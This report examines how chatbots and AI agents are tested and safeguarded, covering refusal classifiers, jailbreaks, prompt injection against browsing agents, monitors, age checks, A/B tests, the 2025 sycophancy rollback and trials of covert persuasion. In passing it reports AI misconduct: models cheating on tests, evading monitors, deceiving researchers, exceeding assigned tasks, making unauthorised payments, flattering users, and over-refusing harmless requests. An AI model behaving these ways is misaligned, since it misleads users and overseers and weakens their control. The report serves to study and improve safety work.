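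The hardest problem is behaviour that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI built the planted-target test only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It then began to measure whether agents seek out other agents. It acknowledged that none of its published measurements covered contact between agents working for the same user in the same session, though it had already noticed such contact inside the company. Open-ended red teaming, which uncovered the imitated voices in GPT-4o, is the best remedy available, but it depends on somebody happening to find the problem in the weeks before launch.

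Even a test of the right behaviour can give misleading results. OpenAI retired one protein-design test after versions of the model worked out from a label in the test software, "single_true", that only one of the five options was correct. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. It also found that models did better when allowed more computing power, so a test with a low limit can make a model look safer than it will be when used by someone who can pay for more. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

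## Safeguards and limits on access at launch

If a ChatGPT subscriber asks GPT-6 Astra for a program that breaks into mail servers through a newly published flaw, the subscriber might be an administrator checking a server or a criminal planning a theft. No single safeguard can reliably distinguish between the two, so OpenAI uses several.

### From refusal to rollback

The first safeguard is the model's training. Astra can refuse a request or answer only part of it, for example by explaining the flaw and how to patch it without writing the attack. With its ordinary safeguards on, Astra completed only 2.4% of the tasks in which OpenAI asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is real. In most cases, then, neither the administrator nor the criminal would get an exploit.

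Chatbots that refuse a larger share of dangerous requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. On the most dangerous biology prompts, Astra answered safely 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, twice Sol's rate. Training a model to refuse is also a weak defence against someone who divides a job into harmless-looking steps and spreads them over several conversations or accounts.

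In higher-risk cases, OpenAI uses classifiers to track patterns of activity inside Astra while it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the product stops sending words to the user until a second check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI also runs every conversation through two tiers of monitoring. A fast classifier flags messages related to biological and chemical dangers or hacking, so the slower reasoning model doesn't have to process all of ChatGPT's traffic. The reasoning model then compares the flagged messages with a list of dangerous kinds of help and blocks answers that are too risky.

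OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives figures for an earlier version of the two tiers, which covered only biology. The fast classifier caught 96.0% of biology content. On a set of difficult cases, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. In a separate test, the chatbot's own training produced safe answers to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates. At that rate, it would answer 121 of 1,000 such prompts unsafely. If the layers failed independently, the two tiers would miss about a fifth of those answers, or about 24.

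Layers often fail together, because a prompt worded to hide its purpose from the model may also get past the monitor. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, meaning attacks that work on many different requests. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could be a single point of failure.

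In SecureBio's tests, Astra with safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Answers to the other 17.1% can vary a lot in risk, and not all of them were dangerous. The stronger safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. Astra allowed 95.3% of these, compared with 99% for Sol.

Limits built into the product restrict all users, including those with harmless aims, so they don't depend on recognising bad intent. ChatGPT agent, for example, had a command line that could fetch only images, certain datasets and related information from the internet. A user who persuaded it to write an attack program would have struggled to launch the attack from there. MacRumors (2025) reported that Pro subscribers got 400 agent messages a month and other paying users got 40, with more available for credits. Such a cap slows down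 anyone who wants to try hundreds of jailbreaks, though OpenAI may have introduced it mainly to save computing power.

If the subscriber keeps rewording the request, OpenAI may review the whole account, first automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then make the model refuse more often, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, remove advanced abilities, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

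OpenAI tested its review process in 2025 by sending it two days of red-teamers' traffic. The process sent all the active red-teamers to human review, and staff banned their accounts. These red-teamers attacked openly and often, so the test doesn't show how well the process would catch a patient attacker with several accounts. Reviews also take time, so they work best against harms that require prolonged help. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need weeks or months of it, while a fraudster may need only one good letter. A mistaken ban can lock a researcher out of an entire account, and OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool".

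When an attack gets past these safeguards, a company can often update a classifier without changing the model. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company raised one monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day after red-teamers found new attacks. A company can also restrict a feature after harm has begun, as xAI belatedly did with Grok's image editing. Rollback removes the new version for every user and helps only if the old one was better, as it was when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in 2025. A jailbreak that works on both versions needs a different fix.

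### Limits on who gets access

A company can also decide who may use a model, or some of its abilities, before any conversation starts. OpenAI did both with Astra. It gave selected organisations the model a few days before paying customers, with the full set of cyber safeguards in place.

The limit on abilities was meant to last longer. OpenAI first opened advanced security work to a small group of alpha testers. Daybreak Blue, a level of access for people who defend computer systems, was to follow. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security, which makes sense because anyone who stole an account would get its privileges. OpenAI is also adding restrictions for high-risk organisations and countries.

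These checks greatly affect what a user can do. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of the proof-of-concept tasks, compared with 2.4% without it, and 76.9% of tasks that simulated attacks for defensive purposes, compared with 7.4%. In another test, however, it fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cyber requests. The administrator with the mail server could therefore get help by applying, while the criminal would have to deceive the reviewers or take over a vetted account.

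Some companies limit a beta to paying subscribers. When ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, Pro subscribers got it on the first day and Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days. Requiring payment limits the number of users at first and makes replacing a banned account more expensive. But it doesn't separate well-meaning users from malicious ones, because both can pay. The company learns little from a subscription about what someone intends to do, and a $20 fee is unlikely to deter a thief who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

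Vetting may make approval harder to get for a self-taught researcher with no employer, or one in a restricted country, than for a large company. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. This caution was reasonable for a model that can attack well-protected systems, but OpenAI also turned away some people who would have used Astra to fix those systems.

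### When the assistant can act

OpenAI released Operator to a limited group in January 2025 as a research preview. It could use a web browser by looking at the screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, its mistakes could have consequences even if the user did not act on them. On 100 ordinary tasks, a version without safeguards made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date.

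OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before it completed a purchase, sent an email or did anything else with an outside effect. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. It was also supposed to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions, and did so 94% of the time. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the work if the user became inactive or left the page. This caution made Operator less useful. On one standard test, it wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

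Asking first also gives the user a chance to stop a prompt injection. In an example from OpenAI, an attacker's email gets an assistant to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. Without protections, the model was susceptible 62% of the time. Adding a warning to its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final version was susceptible 23% of the time. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it.

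That monitor detected 76 of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions. It also raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, a task that takes 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless interruption, if the false alarms were independent. Most alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. If one screen in 100,000 contained an attack, users would see more than 300 false alarms for every real one, and many would probably learn to click past them.

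ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a command line and connections to services such as Google Drive. Because the agent had more tools, a successful prompt injection could do more damage. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory in the agent at launch so that a malicious page couldn't extract what the chatbot remembered about the user. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of cases before financial transactions. The table compares its other scores with those of Operator, which OpenAI had tested with two models.

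| Share of tests passed | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on the screen | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Didn't leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Didn't fetch and leak other data | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The newer product did worse than Operator with o3 on three of the four tests. The prompt-injection scores are for the model alone, so confirmations and monitors would have stopped some of the attacks it missed. Still, failing a third of the tests in the third row is a poor result for an assistant that can read someone's files. Outside researchers also reported an attack hidden in an email in 2025, and OpenAI found that it worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

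### Dots and Muse

OpenAI opened dots to higher tiers on 29 September 2026 and to $20 subscribers on 2 December. Dots work for longer and with less supervision than Operator did. A dot can handle recurring jobs and contact its user by text message, email or Slack, so the user often won't be watching when it acts. OpenAI therefore wrote a confirmation policy specifically for dots and gave it more weight than the one in Codex.

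Such a policy helps some models more than others. In OpenAI's office-work test, the standard policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra had less room to improve, but even with the policy it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, down from 6.8%. A stricter policy might catch more of these, but it would also interrupt users with more questions, which they buy an assistant like this to avoid.

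OpenAI has added a check on purchases that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Before a dot pays through a feature called Wallet, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet also hides the real card number from the dot and the shop. OpenAI is introducing it gradually for adult Pro subscribers in the United States. Wallet protects only payments made through it, and a hurried user can still approve the wrong order.

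To test dots against prompt injection, OpenAI gave them 100 simulated inboxes, each with 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If each email were an independent test, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about one in 5,500, with 95% confidence. But emails in the same inbox aren't independent, and counting whole inboxes gives a much weaker limit of about 3%. In another 2,638 attempts, the attacking program revised a single email after each failure and never succeeded either. These results are a big improvement on Operator's. Human red-teamers did succeed with some attacks, which usually relied on advanced techniques or on very permissive instructions from the user. Users who want fewer interruptions may well give such instructions.

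OpenAI also runs a monitor on Astra that checks for actions the user didn't authorise, and has extended this monitor to dots. The monitor examines the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. But it runs while the model works, so a harmful email may already have been sent by the time the monitor intervenes. Astra can also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers tell it to. Monitoring the whole record of its work is much harder to evade than monitoring its reasoning alone, and in one test a monitor built for the task caught nearly everything when it used the whole record.

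Dots compete with Muse, Meta's personal agent. A fair comparison of their safety would give both assistants the same accounts and malicious emails, then count leaks, wrong payments and unnecessary questions. Counting only leaks and wrong payments would favor an assistant that asked about everything.

### Protections for minors

Age limits are hard to enforce because a chatbot company usually doesn't know how old its users are. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and the age the person gives. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the protections for minors. Adults wrongly treated as minors can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, to restore full access.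 OpenAI had already said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

The January announcement contains no accuracy figure, and even a good age-prediction model would misclassify many people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the model catches 90% of them but also labels 5% of adults as minors. It would miss 10 minors and put 45 adults in the version for teenagers, where they would make up a third of the users. OpenAI can catch more minors by acting on weaker signs that a user is under 18, but then more adults will have to choose between a restricted chatbot and sending a picture of their face.

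OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a more complete version on 18 August. ChatGPT moves users into it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the age model estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's rules for this version bar the chatbot from romantic talk, from fostering emotional dependence and from suggesting that it is conscious or can feel. It also applies stricter rules on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. Other features include break reminders, warnings about uploading private images, and prompts that steer students towards working through an assignment when they want a finished one.

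Parents can link their account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). They can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and control features such as memory. By default, they can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm. The August version added alerts about eating disorders. Relying on alerts protects a teenager's privacy better than full access would, but a parent who gets no alert can't tell whether there was no danger or OpenAI missed it.

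In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, Astra did better than Sol in all six categories for minors, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for minors switched on, so the results don't apply to a 15-year-old who claims to be an adult and gets past the age model. An outside evaluation, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" in October.

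## Experiments with users during and after a rollout

No test before release can fully show how the public will react to a new version of a chatbot, so companies also try new versions on some of their users. They usually run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new version or the current one. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in every other way, so if they behave differently by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause.

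### What an A/B test measures

OpenAI gives a version that has passed its safety checks to a small number of ChatGPT users. The company then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. Their investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

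Companies that build chatbots for entertainment and friendship rely even more on such measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each of eight new models, and seven of them increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on the company's measure of engagement depth. Meta also used thumbs-ups and whether users continued the conversation within ten minutes to select training examples, but it gave more weight to trained annotators' preferences because it found the users' signals noisy. Chai Research, a smaller company, tested a similar method on groups of 10,000 new users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports conversations up to 70% longer and a rise of more than 30% in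 the number of users who stayed.

Training a chatbot to please users may have unintended effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the most aggressively trained one received 28% more of these reactions, with the biggest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But it also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to respond warmly to a goodbye.

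Large A/B tests are good at detecting small changes in common behaviour but poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose each group has 100,000 users. If the new version raises the share who return the next day from 50% to 51%, the difference is more than four times what chance would typically produce. If it also doubles the rate of a harm that used to affect one user in 10,000, the company should expect about 20 cases in the group using the new version and 10 in the other. That difference falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the company will see it only if someone is counting the cases.

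In early 2025, OpenAI had no fixed rule for basing release decisions on A/B test results. It weighed them alongside scores on question sets and the opinions of experts who had tested the model in conversation. Only the safety evaluations could block a release, and these mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a chatbot that flattered its users could pass.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

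OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. To train an update, the company has the model write answers to prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please users.

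For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also give a thumbs-up because the chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI combined this signal with newer training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

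Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, one that employees called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The scores on OpenAI's question sets also looked good.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says they were more concerned about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because a specific warning would have been much harder to dismiss than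 vague unease.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published guidelines for models discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the testers' subjective impressions, and it went with the numbers. Simon Willison thought this was the company's biggest mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, his comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, he was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings in this way before, since it had collected them for years.

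The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once that ChatGPT praised everything. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said the plan had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations praising hunger.

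OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the update had failed. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. It ended about five days after the rollout began. This was a fast response by the standards of the 2024 launches, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

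The rollback also solved less than it seemed to, because the version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic, though less so. This version dated from late March and was known inside the company as GG. Sam Altman had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were at fault, but GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose these gains. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

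### Why approval could not reveal the fault

OpenAI relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to test it. A fault that makes users happier with their answers will pass this kind of test, and may even improve the result. The A/B test correctly found that users preferred HH, but OpenAI mistakenly treated this preference as evidence that HH was good for them.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot. When asked which version they wanted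 to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions. If the users in OpenAI's comparison group had GG, which seems likely, the test compared one sycophantic model with another. Both could have been encouraging delusions without the test showing it.

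The public reacted badly to a model that people in the A/B test had liked, perhaps because most users enjoyed HH but a minority strongly disliked it. Users who believed ChatGPT's praise had no reason to complain. The full release would have reached many more of the users who disliked it, and they could compare examples in public, where absurd flattery is easy to recognise in someone else's screenshot.

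OpenAI learned about the fault from real use, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect. But it could have found the fault without exposing all its users, by running a classifier over conversations from both A/B groups and counting how often each version praised a bad idea. The small test failed because OpenAI measured the wrong thing, so a larger test with the same measures would have given more precise results but still missed the fault.

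### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its A/B tests
- give more weight to the judgement of expert testers
- let volunteers try some versions in an "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations
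- base training more on users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among personalities

OpenAI has carried out the last of these for personalities. By November 2025 users could choose one such as "candid" or "quirky". GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was also less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In a comparison, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

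There is also some evidence that OpenAI's release process has changed. In spring 2025, its research on emotional reliance played no part in its release decisions. By July 2026, it was testing its GPT-Live voice models for emotional reliance before launch. The company decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. That decision fits the promise to block a launch over behaviour. But the case concerned how a model behaved while working alone, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a popular chatbot for being too flattering.

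Some of the other promises are difficult to check. OpenAI said it would use the alpha phase only "in some cases", and nobody outside the company can see how much weight it gives an expert's unease. Commercial pressure also remained. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix for sycophancy and considered it an industry-wide problem.

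### Trials that follow people for weeks

A randomised trial uses the same principle as an A/B test, but researchers recruit people who agree to take part, follow them for weeks and ask about their lives as well as the chatbot. OpenAI ran its first trial of this kind with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after launching the more humanlike voice mode of 2024. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT and answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

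None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper attributed some benefits to the engaging voice, but the revised abstract doesn't. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes in every condition. Heavy use may harm people, but lonely people may also use chatbots more, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't assign the amount of use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier. With about 327 people for each mode, it could easily have missed small effects.

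Later trials varied the chatbot's personality more sharply. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to four points.

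Attachment developed differently, as people's sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people keener to seek AI companionship in future, but did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, compared with the colder versions. This is an early sign of dependence at most, since the trial did not measure clinical addiction. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and it was fairly close to the level the researchers found in typical models of 2025.

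In a three-week study of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. By the end, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen topics where flattery was especially likely to matter, but an A/B test of ratings and return visits would not have detected it.

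The results of the two trials conflict on one point. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, especially with the sycophantic version. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood over time, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. This may be because the appeal of being agreed with fades more slowly than that of simulated friendship. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction would help with faults that users tire of, but it could still reward faults that they come to like more.

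Trials of companion chatbots also give mixed results, partly because they compare the chatbot with different things. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week of daily sessions left people less lonely than a control group on most days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion to three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which texting a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of a chatbot app built for well-being. Its users had more positive feelings than the control group by the fourth week, and the gap had grown by the sixth.

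### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also use its chatbot to influence what people believe. In most experiments on this, people discuss an issue with a chatbot that tries to persuade them, and the effects are large. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. But these experiments guarantee that the persuasive conversation takes place.

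Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it doesn't have to. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally.
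- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one question as a hypothetical vote, the covert campaign shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points.

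One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade, since it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for all participants. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on the subject, compared with 212 in the open group. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received a covert argument because of the instructions.

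Compared with the other participants, the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But its members trusted the chatbot about as much and sent about as many messages, so a company that looked only at usage over those eight weeks would probably have seen nothing wrong.

These results are reassuring about one form of manipulation, but they have limits. The instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers didn't train a model to persuade. A less subtle company could have a larger effect, though it would run a greater risk of being discovered. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected people to change their minds fairly easily, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary use might have an even smaller effect. They cancelled a planned follow-up survey because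 the first effect was so small, and therefore don't know whether either effect lasted.

### What short tests and long trials can detect

| What a new version might change | A/B test of about a week | Trial of several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and return visits in the first days | Detects very small changes | Detects larger changes |
| Appeal that fades, or attachment that grows | Usually too short | Can follow both |
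| Loneliness, friendships and opinions | Only if the company surveys users | Measures them directly |
| A harm to one user in 10,000 | Needs hundreds of thousands of users and someone to count cases | Has far too few people |
| Reactions of people who would never volunteer | Includes them | Misses them |

Even the longer trials last only a month or two, and their participants are paid volunteers. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night may differ from anyone in these trials. A company could partly address these limits by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months and surveying users of both versions who agree to answer. This would combine the realism of a product test with the survey questions of a trial, though it would delay improvements for the group on the old version.

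A trial also takes longer than companies usually wait between updates. GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model when Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026. Companies can therefore rarely use such trials to decide whether to release a particular version. The trials are more useful for learning what to measure before the next release, such as users' satisfaction with their friends.

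### Consent

Everyone in the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim, Velez and their colleagues gave informed consent. Researchers can get informed consent without revealing everything about a study. Velez and colleagues, for example, warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information but didn't tell them which group they were in. They also set up automatic alerts for unsafe conversations. University review boards exempted the Velez study from full review, and Stanford's board approved the trials of sycophancy.

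People in a product test usually don't know they are in one. When they signed up, they may have accepted terms that allow testing, but this is very different from agreeing to try a chatbot with a new personality. Ibrahim and colleagues got ethical approval and each participant's consent before giving a few hundred adults a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. OpenAI, by contrast, unintentionally gave one to hundreds of millions of people, and didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

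Companies have a reasonable defence of A/B tests. They could release the new version to everyone without asking, and a test exposes fewer people to its faults. Asking permission for every change to a button or a phrase would also be tiresome, and the users who agreed might not resemble the rest. People who know they are in an experiment may also behave differently. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their warning may have weakened the effect they were measuring.

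This defence is much weaker when a change could affect someone's mental health, relationships or political views. A user can't easily notice such an effect and may not connect it with the chatbot. For these tests, companies should ask for explicit consent, leave out minors and people who show signs of crisis, and set limits in advance at which they will stop. OpenAI's plan for a voluntary alpha phase is a step in this direction. But volunteers are likely to be keener on the product than most people, so their approval would be even weaker evidence that a new version is safe.

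## Counts and tests of harm after release

Once a chatbot is public, its developer can look for harm in real conversations instead of staged ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports one such search, covering psychosis and mania, suicide, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the shares can't be added up. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

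To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond, and had outside clinicians review them. It then used a detection system to find matching conversations in real traffic. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the raw count would be more than twice the true number. A company can correct for this if it knows how often its system is wrong. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its estimates might change materially, but it didn't publish the system's error rates or the number of conversations it had examined.

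These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Some of these people would have been suicidal or psychotic without a chatbot, and some may have received good advice from it. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often ChatGPT answered badly and what happened to the user afterwards.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that answers falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common. The table gives the three kinds of evidence for this estimate. Clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, and the other two comparisons used the August version of GPT-5.

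| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poor answers in real conversations | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor answers to hard cases, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable answers to hard cases, graded automatically | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |

The first row gives relative reductions, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If ChatGPT had given bad answers each week to 10% of the 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% reduction would still leave about 20,000 people a week getting them. If the starting rate had been 1%, about 2,000 would remain.

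The improvement was probably smaller than the automated tests suggest. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test sets for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled poorly. This tends to favour the newer model, as with the GPT-Live recordings. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and measure its progress, so a mistake in the guides would not show up in the scores.

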